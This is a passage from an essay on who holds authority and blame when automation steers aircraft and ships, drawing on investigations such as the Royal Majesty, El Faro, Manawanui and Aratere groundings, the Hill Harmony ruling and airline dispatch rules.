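The operating company, Buffalo River Aviation, says the pilots could have taken over from Autoland. In a statement reproduced in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), it said that reports of incapacitation were incorrect and that the pilots had decided to leave the system engaged while they monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure.

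Other witnesses support part of this account. A pilot flying nearby told AIN that he heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The Air Current reported that another pilot in the area recorded one of the King Air's crew saying they could transmit only on that frequency. At least one of the two was therefore conscious.

The evidence that the pilots made a deliberate choice is weaker. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, Autoland takes over after an emergency descent only if the pilot does not respond to a check. The lack of a response fits the company's account, but would also fit a busy crew who had not yet decided what to do. The FAA said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board was still considering whether to do so, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone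 Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither agency's statement addressed whether the pilots could fly. The account of the pilots' decision comes from their employer, and The Air Current noted that the pilots had not spoken publicly.

#### Final authority to leave the computer in charge

The aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told The Air Current that this includes partial incapacitation. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes the system as useful in other emergencies as well. Buffalo River Aviation relied instead on the emergency clause in section 91.3. That reading is plausible because the clause covers the part of the regulations that requires pilots to obey the flight manual's limits. If the company's account is right, the pilot-in-command used final authority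 to let a computer land the aircraft.

The crew would have had difficulty staying in command while Autoland flew the aircraft. They could not change radio frequency without cancelling Autoland. The system cannot detect other aircraft and does not respond to TCAS advisories, so a pilot who received one would have to disconnect the system to follow it. It also will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. The manual did not mention the runway limitation, though a monitoring pilot would need to know about it to take over in time.

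Garmin had also persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners. It argued that an aircraft with no working pilot would probably crash anyway, so an imperfect system was much better than none. That reasoning does not apply to an aircraft with two healthy pilots. Garmin said it was learning from the event and might improve the system.

The Air Current thought that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. The landing was safe, so nobody can test that prediction, but it describes the kind of case Elish had in mind.

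### Who can override each system, and how fast

| System | Who can override it | How | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus envelope protection in normal law | The pilots, but not with the sidestick | Switch off air data units or flight computers | Depends on how fast they find the fault; the first Qantas 72 command lasted under 2 seconds |
| Boeing 777 envelope protection | Either pilot | Use more force than the motor, or disconnect the flight computers | At once |
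| MCAS as first built | Either pilot | Thumb switches, then the cut-out switches | Boeing assumed a response in about 4 seconds; MCAS could restart 5 seconds after the pilot released the thumb switches |
| MCAS since 2020 | Either pilot | Pull the column, or use the same switches | At once |
| TCAS advisory flown by hand | The pilot, only if following it would endanger the aircraft; never the controller | Decline to follow it, without manoeuvring the opposite way | The pilot should respond within 5 seconds, or 2.5 if the advisory changes |
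| TCAS advisory flown by the autopilot | The pilot, under the same rule | Disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand | At any time during the manoeuvre |
| Garmin Emergency Autoland | A pilot who is able to fly | Press the autopilot disconnect button | Up to 10 seconds before it takes control after a button press, or 2 minutes after an automatic start; then at any time |

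## Whether the master can know what an integrated bridge is doing

A ship's computer rarely blocks a master's order. SOLAS requires that the crew be able to take manual control of the steering immediately wherever traffic is dense, visibility is poor or navigation is otherwise hazardous. On most ships, they do this by turning a switch and taking the wheel. A master who doesn't take control in time has usually not realised that anything is wrong.

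The master is away from the bridge for much of the day. Other officers take turns in charge, often for four hours at a time, so the master depends on what they notice as well as on what the screens show.

### The *Royal Majesty*

At midday on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 34 hours later it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, in clear weather, 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the error to a loose cable.

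A cable connected the ship's GPS receiver to an antenna on the roof of the bridge. It lay in the open where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver lost the satellites because the cable had come too far out of its connector. The signal returned briefly soon after one o'clock and then failed for the rest of the voyage.

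The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second, then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters on a screen three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The installer had not used its connection for a loud external alarm.

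The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for that mark. STN Atlas, the autopilot's maker, had expected a failed receiver to send blanks or stop sending, while Raytheon, the receiver's maker, had expected other equipment to read the mark. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimated position as if it came from satellites. Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot, while the map on the radar screen showed it on its planned track.

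As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would sound an alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed sensor. The two positions were almost identical, so the alarm never sounded.

### The checks that would have shown the error

The officers had several other ways to discover where they were:

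| Check | What it could have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land | The ship's true position | Two officers said they had compared it with the GPS, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was doing so deliberately |
| First buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | That the ship was not in the lanes | The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy, but glare hid it from view; it was probably another buoy about 15 miles away |
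| Second buoy | The same | The second officer never saw it, but told the master he had |
| Lookouts | That land and shallow water were near | They reported a yellow light, high red lights and later blue and white water ahead; the second officer took no action |
| Radar | Nantucket, less than 12 miles away | The second officer had one radar on a 6-mile range and the other switched off |
| Depth alarm | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | It was still on its harbour setting of zero instead of the usual 3 metres |

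The master telephoned the bridge three times and visited it three times between 16:45 and 22:10 on the last evening. He asked about both buoys and looked at the positions his officers had plotted on the paper chart. But they had copied those positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart's agreement with the radar map did not show that the map was correct.

When the ship swerved at about 22:20, the second officer switched to manual steering at once. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket. He ordered the wheel hard to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

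The NTSB attributed the accident to the watch officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, the cruise line's poor training, and the design of the bridge system. It did not include the master in that statement of probable cause. It thought he had made a reasonable effort to check the ship's progress and that the second officer had "grossly misled" him. But it found that his methods "did not account for the technical capabilities and limitations" of the equipment.

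All four officers, including the master, were on their first ship with an integrated bridge. The second officer had begun standing watches alone after three weeks of training on the job. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought any, and no international rule required it to.

The master had full legal authority and a working steering system, and neither helped until the last few minutes. This supports the critics' point that a commander can be in charge of a system without understanding it. But he could have known about the error, because a comparison with Loran-C would have exposed it. An autopilot that compared two independent receivers, which the NTSB recommended, would also have done so. The NTSB also wanted alarms that continued until someone silenced them, and wrote that the human operator "must have the primary responsibility" for navigation.

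### A satellite fault in 2023

Almost three decades later, on 22 October 2023, another passenger ship, the ferry *Marco Polo*, ran aground while sailing from Trelleborg to Karlshamn in southern Sweden. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK) concluded in *Utredningen om Marco Polos grundstötning klar* (2025) that the accident began with a technical fault in the GPS receiver, which affected the ship's position on the electronic chart.

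The ferry should have passed east of the island of Hanö but went between it and the mainland, according to SHK's *Update on the status of the investigation* (2024). The ferry touched bottom, continued for just over ten minutes and then went hard aground, causing a major oil spill.

The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) does not name the ship it describes, but the details match. The ship was aground, but its electronic chart showed it drifting in water 30 metres deep. A loss of propulsion was suspected, but the chief engineer said the engine was working normally. The master called the rescue centre ashore, where an operator looked at the ship's broadcast track and told him his true position. The master checked and found that the ship was aground only after a second call.

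The master still had the authority to decide what to do, but the operator ashore knew better than he did where the ship was.

### Groundings with the position correct

An accurate position does not help much if the planned route is dangerous. Most large merchant ships now carry an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows the ship's live position on a digital chart. The officer enters a safety contour, a depth line that the ship should not cross, and the system should sound an alarm if the ship is about to cross it.

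On 18 September 2013 the tanker *Ovit* ran onto the Varne Bank, a well-known shoal in the Dover Strait, while following a planned route that went directly over it. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) found in *Grounding of oil/chemical tanker Ovit* that an inexperienced junior officer had drawn the route without supervision and that the master had not checked it before departure. The safety settings did not suit the area, and the audible alarm was off. The officer on watch took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

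The coastguard could have warned the *Ovit* but did not, because the coastguard officer on duty was unqualified, unsupervised and distracted. The ship's officers had been trained on their particular chart system, yet the Nautical Institute notes that neither they nor the master could use it effectively. Training alone therefore does not show that a commander understands the equipment.

Three years later the bulk carrier *Muros* ran aground on Haisborough Sand, off the Norfolk coast, while following a route on its electronic chart. It was stuck for six days. The master had told the second officer to revise the route but had neither seen nor approved the result, according to MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* (2017). The second officer made the changes while keeping watch. Someone had turned off the audible alarm and the guard zone, the area ahead of the ship that the system searches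 for dangers, in the software.

These two masters could have prevented the accidents by looking at the route. When an autopilot follows a line on a chart, approving that line is one of the most important orders a master gives. Holding a master responsible for failing to look seems fair, even if the company and the equipment also deserve criticism.

The *CSL Thames*, a bulk carrier that grounded off Scotland in 2011, is a less clear case. Its officer on watch turned to avoid another vessel and did not notice that he was heading into shallow water. According to *The use of ECDIS Alarms*, published by the shipowners' insurer West P&I, someone had disconnected the audible alarm. The master and officers had taken a general course on electronic charts but none on the model they used, and they did not know that an alarm should have sounded, so they were unlikely to notice its absence.

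### Why officers turn the alarms off

After a series of such groundings, MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, studied how officers use electronic charts on ordinary voyages. They interviewed 155 users and observed work on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018. They published the results in September 2021 as *ECDIS application and usability*.

Officers most valued seeing the ship's live position. Before electronic charts, they had to take bearings or read coordinates and then mark the position on paper, and it was out of date by the time they finished. But the investigators found unsuitable safety settings and disabled alarms, and they traced part of the problem to the charts and software.

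The safety contour is an example. A digital chart contains depth lines only at certain intervals. If an officer sets the contour to 12 metres and the chart has lines at 10 and 20, the system uses the 20-metre line. Large areas of safe water then appear dangerous, and in a shallow sea the ship may have to cross the contour repeatedly. Some officers responded by disabling the alarm or ignoring the contour.

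Automatic route checks caused similar trouble. They could produce so many minor warnings that a planner missed an important one or ignored them all. Complicated menus also kept officers looking at the chart system when they could have been using other sources of information.

The investigators concluded that ECDIS was at best in its "implementation phase", although ships had been adopting it for about 20 years. They agreed that it contributed to safe navigation, and they made no recommendations. Their study relied on interviews and observation, so it cannot show how often crews disable alarms across the world's fleet. It does help explain why a master's order to leave every alarm on might not work, since the crew will probably stop listening to an alarm that sounds all the time.

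*From Paper to Digital*, a later survey of 154 seafarers, found that most thought electronic charts made navigation safer. But it also found that crews still used the safety contour inconsistently and that many respondents worried about insufficient training.

### When the crew don't know what is steering

On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS *Manawanui* was surveying the seabed near a reef off Samoa. The crew knew where they were but did not know what was controlling the ship. It steered with azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push the ship in different directions.

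The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the accident from the ship's voyage recorder. The ship was on autopilot and heading towards the reef when, at 18:14:47, the officer in charge of steering tried to turn right. The thrusters did not respond because the autopilot was holding the heading. The electronic chart's alarm began at 18:15:20, but nobody on the recording mentioned it.

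The officer tried a sharper turn with more power, then put the controls astern. The ship sped up instead of stopping. The officer supervising him called the commanding officer at 18:16:55. She had been in her cabin reviewing the orders for the night and reached the bridge 25 seconds later. The officer at the controls told her that he had the engines full astern. He had set the controls that way, but the thrusters were still pushing the ship forward. The ship hit the reef 39 seconds after she arrived.

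The crew switched off the autopilot almost ten minutes later and regained control of the thrusters, but they could not free the ship. It sank the next day, but all 75 people on board survived.

The court found no evidence of a steering failure or loss of power. The first step in the drill for a failed thruster was to take the ship out of autopilot, and nobody had done it. The commanding officer and the supervising officer both lacked the required qualification for this ship. The officer at the controls held it, but the court found that he had not completed the prerequisite courses.

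The navy first attributed the grounding to "a series of human errors" (NZDF, 2024). *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the navy's release of the full inquiry, listed twelve further factors, including poor training, weak planning and gaps in staffing. The first explanation fits Elish's complaint about blaming the nearest human, but the court also examined the organisation that sent the crew to sea.

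A warship's commanding officer and a merchant ship's master are subject to different laws. Neither the SOLAS rule that protects a master's decisions nor the ISM Code applies to warships. The court sat under New Zealand's Armed Forces Discipline Act. The accident is useful evidence of how people lose track of an autopilot, but it is of little help in understanding a master's legal position.

#### The *Aratere*

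The New Zealand ferry *Aratere* had a similar accident four months earlier, and its crew did have trouble taking back the steering. The ferry had left Picton on 21 June 2024 when the person piloting it pressed a button to make the autopilot carry out a planned 3-degree turn. The ship had already passed the point for that turn, so the autopilot began the next one, a 34-degree turn towards the shore.

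The helmsman, the officer of the watch and the night master of the ferry Aratere each pressed the "takeover" button and turned the wheel the other way, without effect. They did not know that the new steering system required them to hold the button for five seconds or set the same rudder angle at both consoles, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Aratere grounding began with autopilot mistake*. They put the engines astern and got manual steering back 44 seconds before the ferry grounded.

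KiwiRail, the ferry's operator, had fitted the new system in May to four of the bridge's five steering consoles. The autopilot's console still had equipment from another manufacturer. Baird Maritime's *New Zealand accident investigators release interim report on ferry grounding* (2024) reports that the ferry had made 83 crossings in the three weeks after the refit. Yet the crew had not learned from these normal voyages how to take over in an emergency.

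The final report, in May 2026, found gaps in project management, crew training and safety auditing (1News, 2026). The *Aratere* is an exception to the rule that a crew can take back the steering at once, mainly because its crew did not know how. Anyone who knew to hold the button for five seconds could have taken control. The company had chosen the equipment and was in the best position to make sure the crew knew this.

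### Commanding from the cabin

A master commands the ship even while asleep, through written standing orders, which apply throughout the voyage, and often night orders for the hours ahead. These set out how the officer on watch should run the bridge and when to call the master, for example if visibility drops, another ship comes too close or an expected light does not appear.

On the *Royal Majesty*, the company told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, and the master required them to plot it every hour. They were supposed to call him if they failed to see land or a navigation mark when expected. But the company's instructions did not specify how to check the position or require a comparison between GPS and Loran-C. An officer could follow them exactly by repeatedly copying wrong positions from the receiver.

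The rule about missing marks was better, because a buoy does not depend on the ship's GPS. It failed because the second officer did not obey it. A master in the cabin can do little to guard against a false report from an officer except ask for details. This master asked whether his officers had seen the buoys, but not whether they had seen them by eye or only on radar.

Alarm settings serve partly as orders. Setting a depth alarm to 3 metres amounts to an order to warn the officer whenever there is less water than that under the ship, and changing it to zero cancels the order. Officers who come on duty later can read a written order, but they may not know that someone has changed an alarm setting. The master can delegate entering the number but needs some way to find out what it is. One remedy is to write the required settings into the standing orders and have each new watch check the alarms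 against them.

Most of these alarms sound only on the bridge. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot alarm could be heard from about 10 metres away. If the depth alarm had worked, it would have warned the second officer, but he could have silenced it without telling the master.

SOLAS requires most merchant ships to have a watch alarm, which the officer on watch must respond to at set intervals of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer does not respond, the alarm sounds on the bridge and then alerts another officer or the master. This can reveal that an officer has fallen asleep, but not that an awake officer is following the wrong track. The alarm also offers less protection when the master is on watch, as on the container ship *Solong*, which hit an anchored tanker in the North Sea in 2025.

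A chart alarm that also sounded in the commander's cabin would give the commander more time. On the *Manawanui*, it would have begun 95 seconds before the supervising officer called. The commanding officer could then have reached the bridge with about two minutes left instead of 39 seconds. But she would still have had to realise that the autopilot was on, which nobody on the bridge did until nearly ten minutes after the ship hit the reef.

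## Whether companies leave the commander free to decide

A commander who understands the danger must still be willing to act on it, even though safe decisions often cost the company money. SOLAS forbids anyone to restrict a master's decision on safety, but it does not stop a customer from claiming the resulting costs afterwards.

### A bill for the longer route: *The Hill Harmony*

In 1994 the bulk carrier *Hill Harmony* carried two cargoes from Vancouver to Japan. On the advice of Ocean Routes, a weather-routing firm, the ship's charterers ordered the master to follow the great circle, the shortest route over the globe, which curves far to the north on this crossing. The master, who had met heavy weather on a similar voyage some months before, took a longer track further south both times. This added about 7.7 days to the first crossing, according to *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, an article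 in a maritime law journal.

The ship was on time charter, under which the charterer pays by the day and buys the fuel, while the owner supplies the crew. The charterers refused to pay for the extra days and fuel. Under clause 8 of the contract, the master had to sail with the "utmost dispatch" and obey the charterers' orders about the ship's "employment". The contract also excused errors of "navigation". The owner's side argued that the choice of route was navigation and therefore for the master to decide.

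The case took more than two years to get through the English courts. UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony*, a summary by a shipowners' insurer, describes the rulings. The arbitrators found for the charterers. The High Court reversed their decision and held that the master could choose any route, whether or not he could justify it. The Court of Appeal held that he could choose any reasonable route. In December 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored the arbitrators' decision.

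Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001) gives Lord Hobhouse's reasons. He treated an ocean route as part of the ship's employment because it determines how much the ship can earn. The Law Gazette reported the ruling as defining navigation as matters of seamanship. Even without an order, the duty of utmost dispatch would have required the northern route, which 360 ships had taken in three months. The exception for navigation did not apply, because it did not cover a choice not to perform the contract. A wish for calm water was not a good reason to go south, since ships are built to cross rough seas safely.

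The master kept his authority over safety. He could change course to avoid danger, refuse to enter an unsafe port, or leave a port that had become unsafe. Lord Hobhouse added that a master may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk the owner has not agreed to bear, and in extreme cases must refuse it.

Nobody physically stopped this master from sailing south, which he did twice, and the ruling determined who paid for it. But a master who knows that his employer may lose a week's hire has a reason to take the shorter route when the forecast is doubtful. The ruling is also in some tension with SOLAS, under which the test is the master's own judgement. The arbitrators asked whether he had a rational justification, long after the voyage, when everybody knew that the other ships had arrived. A master can probably satisfy both tests by recording the forecast, the state of the ship and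 the reason for the detour before he makes it.

### The *El Faro*

The American cargo ship *El Faro* sank in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, killing all 33 people on board. Its captain, Michael Davidson, was as free to choose his route as any master could expect to be.

The ship had left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the evening of 29 September, when Joaquin was still a tropical storm. NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) found the departure reasonable because the captain had several ways to avoid the storm. One was the Old Bahama Channel, a longer route to the south-west that he had used a month earlier to avoid another storm, Erika.

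#### Asking permission for the return trip

During the voyage, Davidson asked the company for permission to take the Old Bahama Channel on the way home, but he made no such request for the outward trip. At a Coast Guard hearing, investigators noted that the company had emailed him authorising him to change his route. Philip Morrell, an executive at the ship's operator, TOTE Services, replied that the captain had not needed permission and had "total responsibility", including the final decisions on safety, sailing times and route (Insurance Journal, 2016).

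The exchange suggests that neither the captain nor the company considered him wholly free to choose his route, since he asked about a detour and the company authorised it. But he may have asked only out of courtesy, or so that the company could plan for a later arrival. The emails do not show the company keeping him on the dangerous route, because it agreed to the only detour he is known to have requested. The NTSB found no direct evidence that the company had pressed him about the schedule, but thought "inherent pressure" could still have influenced him. Investigators could hardly measure that influence because he did not survive.

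#### Old weather reports and three phone calls

Davidson relied on the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a program that draws the storm and the ship's route on a map. Its files came to his own email address. A separate satellite terminal on the bridge printed the National Hurricane Center's bulletins as plain text. The BVS files took time to prepare, so their storm positions were about six hours behind the bulletins when they arrived, and any delay in downloading them made the positions older still.

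At 04:45 on the last morning, the captain opened a BVS weather software file that had been available since 23:04. Its storm data matched a bulletin that had reached the bridge almost 12 hours earlier. Less than two minutes later the ship's terminal received a new bulletin, and at 05:03 he remarked that he was getting "conflicting reports" about the storm's centre. He never requested more current updates from the BVS supplier, though he could have. NTSB board member T. Bella Dinh-Zarr told the US Senate, in *Are We Ready for the Next Hurricane Season?* (2018), that he most likely did not realise the bulletins were newer than the BVS data. The company had not formally trained its crews on BVS, and the ship's wind gauge, which might have shown which report was right, did not work properly.

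The master's officers had better information than he did. The third mate called him twice soon after 23:00 and suggested a course further south. At 01:20 the second mate, who had heard on satellite radio that the hurricane was strengthening, proposed turning south at 02:00. The master told her to "run it", meaning to keep to the planned route. The recorder did not pick up his voice on the bridge between 20:20 and 04:09.

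By then the wind was tilting the ship to one side. Water entered a hold through an open hatch, cars broke loose, and at about 06:00 the engine lost oil pressure and stopped. The captain ordered everyone to abandon ship at 07:29.

According to NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, an illustrated summary of the investigation, the officers deferred to the captain's authority and experience instead of pressing their case. The Board thought he should have returned to the bridge after they called him, and that more assertive officers might have improved his understanding of the storm. In this case, having a clear final decider was a disadvantage. The *El Faro*'s officers had most of a night to argue, whereas the captain of US Airways flight 1549 had only seconds to choose.

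#### What the company left to him

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first faulted the captain for doing too little to avoid the storm, not using the latest weather information and mustering the crew late. It listed TOTE's poor oversight and inadequate safety management system as contributing causes. The company had not tracked the ship's position relative to the hurricane or helped the captain plan around it. One executive told investigators, "There is no one in the company that formally provides oversight for nautical." The Coast Guard's inquiry also found that TOTE had failed to give its ships nautical support from shore, according to the conclusions PassageMaker published.

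Both critics and supporters of Elish can cite this case. The captain had the power and the time to take a safer route, so he was not a crumple zone, taking the blame for a machine. Yet his "total responsibility" also gave the company an excuse to do nothing. An employee with a current hurricane map could have phoned him that afternoon to say his files were out of date.

The company could probably have gone further and ordered Davidson to take the southern channel. SOLAS would probably not have protected his choice of the direct route, because he seems to have thought it safe enough, not that safety required it. The House of Lords has held that a charterer may choose an ocean route to save money, so an owner may presumably choose one to avoid a hurricane.

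### The captain and the dispatcher

American airlines may not leave a captain as alone as Davidson was. Section 121.533 of the federal regulations makes the pilot-in-command and an aircraft dispatcher "jointly responsible" for planning, delaying and releasing each flight, and section 121.535 extends this rule to the airlines' scheduled international flights. The dispatcher, a certificated specialist on the ground, works out the route, fuel and alternate airports. AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) describes the same division of work today.

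The dispatcher must follow the flight's progress and pass on information needed for its safety. The FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) requires the dispatcher to cancel or replan a flight if "in his opinion or the opinion of the pilot in command" it cannot operate safely as planned. A flight therefore cannot leave unless both agree. If the dispatcher expects thunderstorms to close the destination, the aircraft stays at the gate even if the captain disagrees.

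In flight, the captain has more authority than the dispatcher. Section 121.627 forbids the captain to continue towards an airport if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot get there safely, unless the captain believes there is no safer course. The dispatcher can therefore object to continuing, but the captain, who can see the weather and feel the aircraft, decides what to do.

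The officers of the *El Faro* could suggest a different route, but they could not stop the captain from taking the ship towards the storm. The ship had no dispatcher with a duty to watch the hurricane, who would at least have had to call him. The ISM Code requires a company to have a designated person, a manager ashore who serves as a link between ship and company. The captain did not reach this person until 07:06, seven minutes after leaving a message and about half an hour before the recording ended.

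#### When the dispatcher worries about the schedule

On 31 January 2000, the horizontal stabiliser jammed on an Alaska Airlines MD-83 flying from Mexico to San Francisco, and the captain wanted to divert to Los Angeles. A dispatcher employed by the airline warned him that traffic restrictions there could delay the aircraft's next departure by an hour or more. The captain answered that he did not want to hear about traffic and was concerned about flying past suitable airports. The stabiliser mechanism then failed completely, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board.

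The NTSB attributed the crash to poor lubrication of the mechanism. It also concluded that the airline's staff appeared to have tried to influence the crew to continue to San Francisco. It recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule, and the FAA repeats this advice in its guidance on operational control. The captain resisted the pressure and kept his authority over the decision, but this took attention that would have been better spent on the damaged aircraft.

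#### Extra fuel

Pressure over fuel is usually less dramatic. Extra fuel lets a captain wait out a storm or try another airport, but its weight makes the aircraft burn more. On a ten-hour flight, carrying an extra tonne might use up roughly 300 kilograms of it. Across thousands of flights this is a large expense. Most of the extra fuel turns out to be unnecessary, but a captain's decision to carry it can still be right.

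In 2008, when oil prices were very high, US Airways told eight captains to attend extra training because they had been loading more fuel than their colleagues. Their union called this intimidation, complained to the FAA and bought a full-page newspaper advertisement. The airline denied compromising safety. It had a fair reason to ask why a few captains differed so much from the rest. But a captain who expects to be sent to training for ordering extra fuel may order less, and the flight records would not show that the captain had wanted more.

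### How common is the pressure?

Accidents and court cases are poor evidence of how often companies influence their commanders, because they show only the occasions that led to a death or a lawsuit. They leave out masters who quietly gave way and owners who told a master to take all the time he needed.

Surveys often measure something slightly different from a captain's freedom to decide. In a European survey of safety culture, which the London School of Economics published in 2016, 51% of the 7,239 pilots who took part thought their airline did not take fatigue seriously. That lack of trust matters to a captain deciding whether to extend a tiring day, but the figure does not show how many captains had flown against their own judgement. Participation was voluntary, so pilots with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and the data are now a decade old.

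Researchers would learn more by asking commanders whether, in the past year, they had made a safety decision differently because of what the company might do. They would need to distinguish an explicit order from a hint or a fear, report the response rate, and survey masters and pilots separately. An airline captain usually has a permanent employer and a union, while many masters work under contracts that end with the voyage or a few months later, and an owner can decline to rehire a master without giving a reason. The evidence on how often masters in particular give way to company pressure is too thin to support a percentage.

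### Who proposes the route, and who has to explain

A routing program starts with a model of the ship, including how much fuel it burns at each speed and how much waves slow it down. It combines this with the weather forecast to calculate the time and cost of many routes, and discards those that exceed limits on wind, wave height or rolling. It then recommends the cheapest remaining route, or the fastest if the customer prefers. Whoever sets those limits has already made part of the safety decision, much as Airbus's engineers did when they chose the maximum bank angle.

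The master may still reject the recommendation. But when a program draws the route and also sends it to the owner and charterer, the master has to justify departing from it, whereas an owner who disliked a route the master had drawn used to have to justify objecting. *Hill Harmony*'s master was already in this position in 1994, with only a single bad crossing to cite against Ocean Routes' advice.

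Live data also lets the company ask for an explanation sooner. Crews traditionally reported the ship's position, speed and fuel use to the company once a day, at noon. Sensors on many newer ships send these figures every few minutes. An employee ashore can see within the hour that a ship has slowed down or turned away from its planned track, and can ask why while the master is still dealing with the weather. Under a time charter, the owner normally promises a certain speed and fuel consumption, so the same data may support the charterer's claim for money.

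Some companies have built fleet centres to watch for danger. By 2018 the cruise company Carnival had opened three, in Hamburg, Seattle and Miami, where staff followed its ships' positions and routes in real time. These ships still have a master and full crew on board, unlike ships that a remote operations centre can steer. Staff at a fleet centre could have seen the *El Faro* converging with the hurricane or the *Royal Majesty* drifting off its track, if they had an independent source for the ship's position.

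English law gives owners a further reason to check a route before the ship sails, because they can be liable if the master plans it badly. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held the owners of the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* liable over a defective passage plan that the master and second officer had prepared. The court rejected the owners' argument that planning a route was part of navigation and that the contract therefore excused them from liability for errors in it.

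A company's routing centre can support a master's decisions or put pressure on them, depending on who works there and what they ask for. A manager who phones to say that a hurricane has moved helps the master decide, but one who phones every time the ship falls two hours behind teaches the master not to slow down. Companies have records of both the recommended routes and the tracks the ships sailed, which could show which happens more often. However, those records would not show why a master followed a recommendation, and companies have little reason to publish the ones that make them look bad.

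A shipping company could reduce the risk by borrowing the American dispatch rule. The master and a qualified mariner ashore would both have to approve a passage through forecast heavy weather, and either could insist on waiting or going around. Once the ship was in the storm, the master alone would choose the heading and speed, because people ashore could not feel how the ship was moving in the waves.

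## Whom courts and prosecutors hold responsible

After a serious accident, victims and their families sue for money. Prosecutors can seek a fine or a prison sentence, and the authority that issued the commander's licence can take it away. Airlines and shipowners, or their insurers, pay most of the damages even when the commander was at fault, but a commander sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally.

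### Who pays the victims

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs passengers' claims on most international flights. If an accident on board kills or injures a passenger, the airline must pay for proven losses up to roughly $200,000 even if nobody was negligent. Above that amount, it can avoid paying only by proving that neither it nor its staff were negligent, or that someone else was solely to blame. The passenger does not have to show whether the captain or the autopilot failed, and an airline that blames the autopilot can pursue the manufacturer separately. *American Airlines Hit with $9.6M Verdict in Stroke Victim's Suit* (Casady, 2025) reports one such claim, by a man who had a stroke over the Atlantic.

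Where no treaty applies, most legal systems make an employer pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work. The victim can usually sue the employee too, but has little reason to, since the employer has the insurance. In 1957 the House of Lords held that an English employer could reclaim damages from a careless lorry driver. British insurers then agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully.

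Pilots of small charter aircraft may have less protection. In January 2026 a US appeals court upheld a $2.3 million judgment for a professional fisherman after a charter crash, rejecting the pilot's argument that the case had been decided under the wrong international law (Curley, 2026, *11th Circ. Won't Sink Pro Angler's $2.3M Plane Crash Award*).

Tanker crews have the clearest protection. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the shipowner must pay for oil pollution up to a limit, whether or not anyone was at fault, and must carry insurance for it. Article III(4) does not prevent prosecution, but it bars pollution claims against any crew member, including the master, unless that person intended the damage or acted recklessly and knew that it would probably result.

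### Losing a licence when nobody is hurt

A licensing authority can act even when no one is hurt. In October 2009 the two pilots of a Northwest Airlines A320 flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. They were using their laptops while the autopilot held the aircraft steady, as they had set it to do, and they did not answer controllers for over an hour. The flight landed safely, so the passengers had little to sue for, but the FAA revoked both pilots' licences within a week.

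### A collision under "robot control"

An early American court case also involved an autopilot that worked. On 18 July 1947 an army fighter flying on autopilot at 220 miles per hour hit a small plane over Wauseon, Ohio, killing its 23-year-old pilot and his 18-year-old passenger. The army pilot said he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals. He had not seen the other plane and learned of the collision only after returning to base.

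In *Brouse v. United States*, Judge Freed (1949) did not accept that the pilot had kept a proper lookout. He held that the duty to keep a lookout "is unavoidable" for those in charge of an aircraft under "robot control", particularly on an established airway. The families had sued the US government as the pilot's employer, and it had to pay them just under $20,000 in total.

The ruling supports Elish's observation that courts have treated the pilot as responsible even when a machine is flying. But this autopilot could not detect other aircraft, so the pilot had no reason to leave the lookout to it, and he could have kept watch himself. The government paid the damages.

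### Cali: sharing the bill with the suppliers

Data supplied by another company contributed to the crash of American Airlines flight 965. On the night of 20 December 1995, the Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when its pilots lost track of their position. They wanted to fly to Rozo, a beacon near the airport, and entered R, its code on their paper chart, into the flight management computer. In the computer's database, R brought up a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it, and the crew noticed too late to avoid a mountain. The crash killed 159 people, and four survived.

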